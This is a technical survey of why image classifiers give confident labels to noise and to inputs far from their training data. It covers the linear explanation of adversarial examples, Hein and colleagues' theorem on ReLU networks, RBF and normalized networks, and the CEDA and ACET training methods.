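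Nguyen and colleagues had taken on the harder task of finding an image for every class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a quick way to do this too. Their method starts with a noise image and takes one gradient step, where Nguyen and colleagues had taken many. If the step fails, the method tries again with a new noise image. On CIFAR-10, a single step succeeded 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks, even though the network had never labelled plain noise a truck. Airplanes were the hardest class, at 24.7%, but still took only about four attempts on average.

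The researchers concluded that evolution was overkill, "or perhaps only needed on ImageNet", and that the geometric patterns in the evolved images came from the search procedure. The reservation about ImageNet matters because, as they acknowledged, a step towards one of its thousand classes is more likely to raise the score of another by accident. AlexNet's confidence in static rose only after a long search.

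### Why the scores grow with distance

In softmax regression, the logit for class k is

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$$

where w_k is a vector with one weight per pixel and b_k is a constant. Moving the image a distance t in the direction of w_k adds t times the length of w_k to the logit, and this growth has no limit. Doubling every pixel value doubles all the weighted sums, and therefore the gaps between them as well. Softmax turns wide gaps into near certainty.

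Noise that is large enough can get a confident label without pointing along any particular weight vector. If each pixel has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the weighted sums for classes j and k is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ‖w_j − w_k‖. With only two classes, no constants, and a standard deviation of 1 for this difference, confidence exceeds 90% on 2.8% of noise images. Tripling σ raises that share to 46%, and multiplying σ by ten raises it to 83%.

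On MNIST, the noise is about three times as long as a typical digit. An image's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, which for this noise is typically about 28, the square root of 784. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, with a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a typical digit has a length of about 9.4. An entirely white image, the longest valid image of that size, has a length of 28, about the same as the noise.

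But about half of the noise images' pixel values are negative and another 16% are above 1, so no scanner could produce them. The noise is also far from the digits in both numerical distance and appearance. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report a test on noise that stayed within the valid range or had a vector as short as a digit's, so we can't tell from their MNIST figures how much of the effect came from length. The CIFAR-10 result is less open to this objection. Preprocessing gave the photographs in their other CIFAR-10 experiments a standard deviation of about 0.5, so if the noise test used the same data, the noise varied only about twice as much as the photographs.

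The paper nevertheless concludes that a random input to a model built from linear parts is "overwhelmingly likely to be processed incorrectly". This conclusion is too general, because the result depends on how the random inputs are drawn, and softmax regression gave no confident label to 40% of the noise vectors even though they were very long.

### The same account of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues developed the linear explanation mainly for adversarial examples. Consider changing every pixel of an image by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the weighted sum rises by

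$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

With n = 784 pixels, an average weight size of m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the increase is 9.8. If the direction of each pixel's change were random instead, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical total would be only εm√n, or 0.35, for weights of equal size. Unlike an adversarial example, which is a small change in a carefully chosen direction, a noise image is a large change in a random direction.

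For deep networks, the researchers used the sign of the gradient of the training loss to set the direction of each change, and called this the fast gradient sign method. With an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, the method caused softmax regression to mislabel 99.9% of test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%, and the maxout network to mislabel 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too linear, not too nonlinear as researchers had previously suspected. Engineers design ReLU and maxout units to behave largely linearly because this makes networks easier to train. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 back and forth along the direction given by the gradient sign and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits formed long, nearly straight segments. The network labelled the image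 correctly only in a narrow band around the original, wrong labels persisted over long stretches, and the predictions became extreme as the image turned into rubbish.

The linear account may also explain why different networks often give the same wrong label, as they did with many of the evolved images. If they all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, they should make similar mistakes. The researchers tested this with adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%, still far above chance, so linearity may not be the only thing the networks share.

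### Linear units and RBF units

An RBF unit responds to how close an input is to a stored centre μ:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\left((x-\mu)^{\top} \beta \, (x-\mu)\right)$$

Here β is a matrix that makes the exponent negative everywhere except at the centre. If β is −½ times the identity matrix, the output is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.011 at a distance of 3 and about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ at a distance of 28. The RBF network's 0% error rate on noise therefore follows almost directly from the formula.

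The fast gradient sign method still caused the RBF network to mislabel 55.4% of test digits, but the network's average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A user would have had reason to distrust the wrong labels because the confidence was so low.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe the choice between linear and RBF units as a trade-off between recall, the share of a class's real examples that a unit responds to, and precision, the share of its responses that are correct. A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, so it picks up new examples easily but responds too strongly to unfamiliar inputs. An RBF unit responds only near its centre, so it makes few such mistakes but misses real examples that have moved away from the centre, such as a digit shifted sideways by a few pixels.

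Stacking RBF units in layers might combine the advantages of both. The researchers tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model that resisted adversarial changes had a high error on its training data. They concluded that favoring models that are easy to train had led to models that are easily misled, though they hoped better training methods would eventually remove this conflict. Buckner adds that it isn't clear how a network could categorize images correctly without some linear operations.

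These failed training runs show that the combination was hard to achieve in 2014, but they don't show that it is impossible. On handwritten characters, using RBF units may sacrifice little accuracy. Vasconcelos cites a comparison by Lee in which RBF networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar stored examples, could match the accuracy of standard networks if the training set was large enough. They also readily rejected random shapes that the standard networks accepted. Photographs are harder because the same object can appear in many positions, sizes and lighting conditions.

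Vasconcelos proposed using a standard network to choose the label and a separate "guard unit" for each class to reject inputs that were too unlike the average of that class's training images. In the simplest version, the guard unit measured likeness as a weighted sum of the input's pixels, with the average image as the weights. This score is linear, so if pixel values are unlimited, an input can pass just by having large enough values. Another version used Euclidean distance, which accepts only inputs inside a sphere around the average image.

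Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that generative models would resist fooling. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, on adversarial examples. It models the digits themselves and can also classify them. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary MNIST digits and 97.5% on adversarial ones, so being generative is evidently not enough to protect a model from small, deliberate changes to its input. The test did not include noise, where an estimate of how likely the input is might be more useful.

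### Training on noise

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to reject Gaussian noise. Its error rate on the noise fell to zero, and it still classified ordinary digits as well as before. But the network was still vulnerable to noise altered by one fast gradient sign step. As with the retraining on CPPN images, it may have learned only the style of the noise it was trained to reject, perhaps from the many negative pixel values.

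The classic defence of adding a rubbish class with a constant logit has a related weakness, because the real classes' linear scores grow with distance from the training data and the constant doesn't. Suppose the constant is 0. If an input gives the real classes logits of −98, −99 and −100, the rubbish class gets almost all the probability. But if noise gives one of the real classes a logit of 30, the rubbish class gets almost no probability.

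Vasconcelos had found similar limits to training on random patterns. With two-dimensional data, he could close the decision boundaries around the known classes by placing negative examples on all sides. He could not do this for 384-pixel images, because the surrounding space is vast and nobody knows in advance which parts of it matter. He trained one network on 1,000 handwritten digits and another on the same digits plus random black-and-white patterns, then tested both on 7,800 handwritten letters that they should reject.

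The networks accepted a label only if its output exceeded all the others by a set margin. With a margin of 0.15, training on random patterns raised the share of letters rejected from 17% to 28%. With a margin of 0.55, the share rose only from 48% to 53%, and with 0.65 it fell from 64% to 60%. Perfect rejection was impossible because some letters, such as O and I, look the same as digits. He concluded that the benefit depended on how well the random patterns happened to represent the inputs the network would later have to reject.

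### A challenge to the linear explanation

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A piecewise-linear network divides its input space into regions and computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses from one region into another. They applied it to lines between test images and the adversarial examples made from those images with the fast gradient sign method.

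If the network were linear around a test image, a line from the image towards an adversarial example would stay within one linear region, but these lines crossed many. In one set of tests, the median line towards an adversarial example crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The network thus appeared to be unusually nonlinear in adversarial directions.

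If the many small regions had nearly the same slope, the linear explanation would still be a good approximation. The researchers therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer regions along the same lines. These networks were both more linear and more robust than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

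This is strong evidence against a literal version of the explanation, in which the network is close to a single linear function between an image and its adversarial counterpart, but weaker evidence against the broader version. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a change only has to be large enough and point roughly in the direction of the gradient, and their method does fool most networks in a single step. A function can also be rough at a small scale while rising steadily over a longer distance, as the logits did when Goodfellow and colleagues moved the image of a 4.

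Sotoudeh and Thakur tested only the short lines between real images and adversarial examples, so their result doesn't carry over to noise. The explanation for noise requires logits to grow with the length of the input, which can happen however many linear regions the network has. In a ReLU or maxout network with no constant terms, doubling every pixel value exactly doubles every logit. Real networks have constant terms, but these matter less as the input gets longer. Hein and colleagues proved their 2018 theorem for these long inputs.

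## The 2018 proof that ReLU networks become certain far from their data

Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers drives a ReLU network's confidence to 1. This asymptotic overconfidence occurs regardless of the network's number of layers or accuracy. The proof first shows that the network eventually behaves like a single affine function along any ray, then applies the same arithmetic as for softmax regression.

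### Linear regions

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given input each unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged and every unit that is off contributes nothing. The network is then a chain of affine functions, which is itself affine:

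$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list with one constant per class. The row for class k, written v_k, contains the slope of that class's logit with respect to each component of the input.

A linear region is a set of inputs that share a pattern of on and off units. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it has finitely many regions, although the number may be astronomical. Each region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. This is because each first-layer unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, so fixing its state confines the input to one side. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's sums are also affine functions of the input, so their boundaries are flat too, and the same holds for each later layer. The region is the set of inputs on the required side of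 all N boundaries, and such a set is always convex.

Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 2). Its two logits are

$$f_1(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad f_2(x) = 2\max(0, x-2)$$

The units switch on at x = 0 and x = 2, which gives three regions. Below 0, both logits are 0. Between 0 and 2 they are x and 0, and above 2 they are x and 2x − 4.

The same description fits networks with convolutional layers, residual connections, average or max pooling, and leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs. All of these are linear or piecewise linear. The description also fits networks with batch normalization, which after training applies a fixed affine function to each value.

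For any input x, the multiples tx trace a ray from the origin as t grows from zero. The ray can cross from one region into another, but it can't return to a region it has left, because each region is convex and would have to contain every point in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray stays in a single region from some value of t onwards. This is Lemma 3.1 in the paper. In the example, the ray to the right enters its final region at x = 2, and the ray to the left does so immediately.

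### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 assumes that in every linear region, no two rows of V are identical. Then for almost every input x, there is a class k for which

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(tx)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(tx)}} = 1$$

So the network's confidence reaches any level below 1 at some multiple of x. "Almost every" has its mathematical meaning, which is that the exceptions together have zero volume.

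The proof starts in the region where the ray ends up. There the logit of class j is

$$f_j(tx) = t\,s_j + a_j, \qquad s_j = v_j \cdot x$$

where s_j is the rate at which the logit grows along the ray. Let k be the class with the largest rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of f_k gives

$$p_k(tx) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-t(s_k - s_j) + a_j - a_k}}$$

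Every difference s_k − s_j is positive and the constants a_j − a_k are fixed, so each exponent falls without limit as t grows. The sum therefore shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1.

The last step is to show that a single class has the largest rate. Classes j and k have the same rate only if (v_j − v_k) · x = 0. Because the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat slice through the input space with no volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all the slices together have no volume either.

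In the example, the right-hand ray ends in the region where the logits are x and 2x − 4.

| x | f₁ | f₂ | Top class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | tie | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0.9975 |
| 14 | 14 | 24 | 2 | 0.99995 |

If all the training data lay between 0 and 4, the network's confidence in class 2 would still approach 1 further to the right. On the left, both hidden units are off, both rows of V are zero, and confidence stays at 0.5 however far x goes. The condition on the rows excludes this case.

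Hein and colleagues call that condition very weak, and could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output was constant anyway. The example shows that a violation might arise if every unit is switched off in some direction. This seems unlikely in a network with thousands of units, though small networks can come close. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, trained a classifier on two interlocking crescents of points and found that about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in one region extending to a corner, had at least one slope of exactly zero. A zero slope doesn't mean that two rows are identical, but it does show that parts of a network can stop responding to changes in the input far from the data. Even where two rows are identical, the theorem fails only for rays that end in that region, and only if the two classes tie for the highest output.

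The zero-volume exceptions are easier to see in the red and blue classifier, whose logits are 2x and −2x. Confidence is 50% everywhere on the vertical line between the clusters and below 99.9% in a strip about 3.5 units wide around that line. Because the strip's width is constant, it covers 11% of the circumference of a circle of radius 10 around the origin but only 0.11% at radius 1,000. A point that moves far enough in a random direction almost always leaves the strip.

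### What the theorem leaves open about boundaries

The theorem guarantees that a network assigns almost every distant point to some class with high confidence, but not that every class includes distant points. In the one-input example, the network predicts class 1 only between 0 and 4, so that region is bounded on both sides, and it predicts class 2 everywhere further right. A ReLU network can therefore enclose one or more classes within a closed boundary, as long as another class covers the space outside.

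That other class could be a rubbish class. A constant logit for it doesn't work, as the previous section explained, but a logit that grows in every direction would. For the red and blue classifier, one could add

$$f_{\text{rubbish}}(x, y) = 5(|x| + |y|) - 30$$

A ReLU network can compute this exactly, since |x| is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The network then labels points red only inside a triangle with corners at (0, 6), (0, −6) and (10, 0), which comfortably contains the red cluster. It now labels the point a thousand units up, which the original classifier labelled red, as rubbish with near certainty. The theorem still holds, but the network now becomes certain of the right class.

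Hein and colleagues conclude that the problem seems impossible to prevent without modifying the architecture. This is correct for a network whose outputs are all ordinary classes. A network with a rubbish output can label distant inputs as rubbish, but it is difficult to train the rubbish logit to grow fastest in every direction, including those that no training example covers. Replacing softmax with separate sigmoids also allows a network to reject an input, but Goodfellow and colleagues' network with sigmoids still accepted most of its noise images.

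### Why temperature, thresholds and ensembles do not remove the effect

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before softmax. Engineers choose T after training, often to make a network's confidence on ordinary test data match its accuracy. In the proof, this replaces each gap t(s_k − s_j) with t(s_k − s_j)/T, which still grows without limit, so confidence still approaches 1. In the one-input example, a temperature of 10 lowers the confidence at x = 10 from 0.9975 to 0.65. The confidence returns to 0.9975 at x = 64, which is ten times as far from the tie as x = 10, and reaches 0.99995 at x = 104.

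A reject option, in which the classifier gives no label when its confidence is below a threshold, rejects inputs near a boundary between classes, such as x = 4, but accepts the distant ones it should catch. With a threshold of 0.9999, the example network rejects everything up to about x = 13.2 and accepts everything beyond.

Other measures of uncertainty don't obviously work better. Ulmer and Cinà studied what happens as one component of the input grows, for example when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data in a single measurement. They considered four scores: the largest softmax probability, the variance among the probabilities that several networks give, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information between prediction and weights, which measures how much the networks disagree. If no slope is zero in any network's final region, each score settles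 at a fixed value. They conclude that none of the scores can reliably identify unfamiliar inputs.

The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the proof, which doesn't determine the fixed value. Suppose five networks each become certain far from the data. If all five choose the same class, their average confidence tends to 1. If three choose one class and two choose another, it tends to 0.6, which a threshold would catch. So whether an ensemble helps depends on whether its members disagree far from the data, where nothing in training made them agree or disagree. On the two crescents, an ordinary ensemble still showed large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. An ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ showed less of this pattern.

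### Networks that respond to distance

Hein and colleagues proved a contrasting result for RBF networks. In their version, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the N training inputs x₁ to x_N:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The number γ sets how quickly the bumps fade, and the coefficients α_kl set their height for each class. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let α be the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients, the sum of |α_jl − α_kl| over all the bumps. Theorem 3.2 states that if

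$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

then the probability of every class lies within ε of 1/K.

Each bump is at most e^(−γr²) at distance r or more, so no two logits can differ by more than αe^(−γr²). The condition makes that difference at most log(1 + Kε), which is too small for softmax to move any class's probability more than ε from an even split. The paper describes the network as trained with cross-entropy, but the proof holds for any coefficients.

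With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, the distance threshold is √(ln(10 / ln 1.1)) ≈ √(ln 105) ≈ √4.65 ≈ 2.2. So at any point more than 2.2 units from all the training data, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

Unlike the theorem about ReLU networks, this one specifies a distance, but whether that distance is useful depends on γ. It rises to about 22 with γ = 0.01 and to about 68 with γ = 0.001. An RBF network with bumps as wide as those at γ = 0.001 would have no guarantee for any valid image, because two MNIST images can be at most 28 units apart. Narrower bumps make the guarantee apply closer to the training data but reduce recall, the trade-off that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Hein and colleagues considered it a very important open problem to prove something similar for a class of neural networks.

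The growth that makes a ReLU classifier certain far from its data can also help detect unfamiliar inputs if a density model replaces the usual output layer. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem of this kind about a model called NatPN. In NatPN, a ReLU network converts the input into a list of features, and a density model estimates how common such features were in training. By the same lemma about rays, the features of tx eventually become an affine function of t and grow without bound, so their density falls to zero. The model therefore ends up with no evidence for any class. The proof assumes that the rows of V are linearly independent, a stronger condition than Hein and colleagues' requirement that the rows differ. If all the features stopped changing in some direction, the density could stay high there.

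### How far is far enough

In the proof's formula, the distance at which a network becomes certain depends on how fast the gap between the logits grows along the ray and how far the ray travels before it reaches its final region. With two classes, confidence reaches 99.9% when the gap reaches 6.9. That takes roughly 7 units of t if the gap grows by 1 per unit, and roughly 7,000 if it grows by 0.001. The theorem sets no lower limit on the growth rate and no upper limit on the distance to the final region.

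Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon the outputs of ReLU networks become straight lines. They proved that, for an idealized two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimally small steps, the slope along a ray approaches its final value with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost straight immediately outside the range of the training data, with a straight line accounting for more than 99% of their variation. These networks predicted numbers rather than classes, and they minimized squared error rather than cross-entropy. The result also doesn't establish how steep the lines are, so a classifier's logits may become straight soon after leaving the data but separate only much farther away.

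Hein and colleagues measured the distance on four normally trained classifiers: a LeNet for MNIST and ResNets for SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They generated 10,000 noise images with pixel values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and looked for the smallest factor, 1 or more, by which they had to multiply each image to get 99.9% confidence. Multiplication pushed most of the images outside the valid pixel range, so they also moved each one back into it and checked whether confidence was still above 95%. The last column below is calculated from the median factor, since this step changes any value above 1 to exactly 1.

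| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after return to valid range | Values at the maximum, at the median factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 33% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 90% |

The search always succeeded, as the theorem predicts, and the factors are modest. On MNIST, the typical multiplied image has a length of about 24, less than the 28 of an all-white image, so the network is close to certain at lengths that possible images can have. On CIFAR-10, the typical length is about 260, nearly five times that of an all-white image, so the network becomes close to certain well beyond the length of any possible image.

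The figures for valid images need a cautious reading because noise multiplied by 28 and returned to the valid range is a mostly white picture with scattered darker or coloured dots. For SVHN, the 10,000 trials come close to testing one image 10,000 times, and a confident label for white pictures would explain nearly the whole result. On MNIST, two thirds of the pixels keep varied grey values, so the 98.7% is better evidence of confidence on noise in general. The test shows that multiplying an image can produce high confidence inside the valid range, though the theorem doesn't imply this. Hein and colleagues' training methods, which aim to lower confidence on noise, greatly reduced the share of confident labels on the valid images, but they can't stop confidence from eventually rising as images are multiplied beyond that range.

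### Inputs of which only some components grow

Unlike pixel values, dates, blood measurements and sums of money have no fixed upper limit. Often one such quantity becomes extreme while the rest of the input stays ordinary. Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover this case, because it concerns multiplying the entire input by a single factor.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended it. Their networks predict how severe a patient's disease is from a brain scan and the time of the scan. When the prediction concerns a date long after the training data, the time grows but the scan stays within the usual range. To handle this, they split the input into a growing part u and a fixed part w. A unit in the first layer then computes

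$$W_u\,(t u) + \left(W_w\, w + b\right)$$

The expression in the brackets doesn't change with t, so it acts as a constant. The result is a smaller ReLU network that takes only u as input, and Theorem 3.1 applies to it.

The proof omits the requirement that the smaller network also satisfy the theorem's condition. Suppose the logits are u + w and u + 2w, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. The rows of V are then (1, 1) and (1, 2), which differ as the theorem requires. But if only u grows, the gap between the logits stays at w, and with w = 1 the confidence is 0.73 for every value of u. The corollary is therefore false as stated, and a network that ignored the date would be the simplest exception. For the corollary to hold, the rows must also differ in the columns that belong to the growing components. Ulmer and Cinà had already proved a version for a single growing component, and they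 stated this condition explicitly, along with the stronger requirement that V contain no zeros.

With that repair, the extension is sound, and in practice it probably covers most networks that use the growing quantity at all. It also follows from the geometry, because letting some components grow while the others stay fixed traces a ray that starts away from the origin, and the argument about convex regions works for a ray from any starting point.

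Hoffmann and Klein maintain that the limiting behaviour already appears at practical time horizons, but their evidence is mixed. In a simulation with ten levels of severity, they trained a network on scans from a period of a little over a year and tested it on dates up to about four and a half years away. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence, was 0.64. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy can't exceed this error, so average confidence was at most about 0.78. The network was badly overconfident, but on average still some way from certain.

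They also used real scans, with training data from 2005 to 2008. For a network given only the current scan and its date, the calibration error rose from 0.10 on test scans from the training period to 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on later ones, though the last figure comes from only 11 scans. The patients had also aged and their disease had progressed, and the network's predictions were much worse, which raises the calibration error even if confidence stays the same. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the growing date from everything else that changed in those years.

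### Saturating units, smooth units, normalization and attention

Theorem 3.1 depends on piecewise-linear units, and many current networks have other components.

A sigmoid or tanh unit levels off for large inputs. If the last hidden layer consists of such units, every logit is a finite sum of bounded terms, so confidence can't tend to 1, but it may still level off at a high value. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small sigmoid network to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3, where the largest correct answer is 9. Outside that range, its output kept rising until it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Two logits that behaved this way could easily end up 10 apart, which is enough for a confidence of 0.99995. Vasconcelos found confident labels far from the data long before ReLU units became common.

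Transformers often use GELU units, which are smooth approximations of ReLU units. GELU units have no linear regions, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to networks that use them. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks on x². The outputs of 14 kept growing in both directions, and the output of the other flattened out on one side.

The proof can be adapted to networks that consist only of affine layers and GELU units, without normalization. Along a ray, the sum in each first-layer unit is a multiple of t plus a constant. If the coefficient of t is positive, the GELU output approaches that sum as t grows. If it is negative, the output approaches zero, and if it is zero, the output doesn't change. Each unit's output therefore approaches a straight line in t, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits. If one class's logit has the largest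 slope, that class's probability tends to 1, as in a ReLU network.

Layer normalization changes the outcome. It takes the n values in a layer, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Multiplying all the values by a thousand also multiplies μ and σ by a thousand, so the normalized values stay the same. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. They showed that one layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every input, and that without any, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. In tests with small ReLU networks on one-dimensional data, the outputs of ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training range,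 while the outputs of networks with layer normalization quickly levelled off.

The guarantee depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that some networks with layer normalization can fit their training data as well as possible and still, for suitable weights, produce outputs of any size. For networks that normalize immediately before the output layer, as vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 do, a bound follows without any assumption about training. A normalized list of n values has a length of √n, so apart from constants, the gap between two logits is at most

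$$\sqrt{n}\,\lVert w_j - w_k \rVert$$

where w_j and w_k are the output weights of the two classes. (Networks usually rescale the normalized values by learned amounts, which alters the bound but keeps it finite.)

Even when the gap has a finite bound, a network can be nearly certain. With n = 768, as in ViT-B/16, and a weight difference of length 0.5, the gap can reach nearly 14, which gives a confidence above 0.99999 when there are two classes. Gupta and colleagues' search for fooling static reached a higher median confidence on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, a ReLU network to which Theorem 3.1 does apply. Their static consisted of valid images, so the limit in the theorem does not explain either network's confidence.

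Attention, which transformers use to relate the parts of their input to one another, multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. A network with attention is therefore not piecewise affine, so the lemma about rays doesn't cover it. Ziomek and colleagues extend their bound to infinitely wide networks with attention if the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. Rocha and colleagues argue by analogy, without a proof, that transformers inherit the problems of simpler networks because every block contains an ordinary feed-forward network. They restrict their claim of unlimited growth to regression networks without normalization, partly because networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar data instead.

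The theorem's premise also fails for language models. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token selects a vector from a fixed table. The theorem requires scaling an input up without limit, which a fixed table doesn't allow. Ulmer and Cinà make the same point about categorical data in general, where a proof can't rely on limits and would have to compare the training data with the new data directly.

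## Attempts to make confidence fall away from the data, 2018 to 2026

Theorem 3.1 shows that the problem comes from the network's architecture, and the cross-entropy loss depends only on the training examples. Since 2018, researchers have tried also training on unfamiliar inputs, adding a model of how common each input is, and averaging predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Most of these methods work well on one or two of the following kinds of input and poorly on the rest: inputs numerically very far from the training data, noise, and sharp photographs of unfamiliar things.

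### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues published a training method alongside their theorem. It adds noise images to every batch and penalizes confidence on them. If Z is a random noise image, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \log p_k(Z)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the average logarithm of the network's confidence on noise, which is lowest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, this term ranges from −2.3 when the probabilities are equal to 0 when the network is certain. The researchers called this method CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) and used noise images for half of every batch. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half had random pixel values. They blurred all the noise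 images and then stretched the contrast back to the full range.

CEDA penalizes confidence only at the noise images it happens to draw. A second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), searches the surroundings of each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and penalizes that instead. The second term becomes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

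Here u is an image that differs from Z by at most 0.3 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search takes 40 gradient steps for each noise image, so training takes far more computation than usual, about as much as standard training against adversarial examples. For the tests on adversarial noise, the researchers kept the same range but took 200 steps.

The table shows the MMC of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

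| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
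| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA lowered confidence on blurred noise to the minimum, but a short search starting from the same noise still found images that the network labeled with near certainty. As with the retraining on evolved images, the network had learned to recognize the examples it was given. ACET lowered confidence throughout the range it searched. On MNIST, CEDA alone was enough, with a mean maximum confidence of 0.102 on adversarial noise. ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which were not used in its training, but not enough to help detect them, since the AUROC was 51%, about the same as guessing.

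Neither method helped with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.764 with both normal training and ACET, and the AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.2%. House numbers are the exception, possibly because blurry close-ups of digits resemble the blurred noise more than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles that of the training data. The other networks fit this pattern. For one trained on handwritten digits, ACET lowered the MMC on pictures of clothing from 0.654 to 0.239, but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752.

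ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so Theorem 3.1 applies to them. When Hein and colleagues repeated the previous section's scaling test on them, the networks again always reached 99.9% confidence.

| Training data | Test error, normal | Test error, ACET | Median factor for 99.9% confidence, ACET | Above 95% confidence after return to valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.66% | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
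| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.52% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.44% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.24% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

ACET reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, the network became certain only so far from the data that it hardly matters in practice. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the factor at which it became certain rose from 28.1 and 8.1, respectively, to between 45 and 50. On CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 with or without ACET, which contradicts the paper's general statement that ACET raises it significantly. Yet the share of valid CIFAR-100 images that received confident labels fell from 99.8% to zero. ACET therefore lowered confidence on valid images without necessarily lowering it on inputs beyond them.

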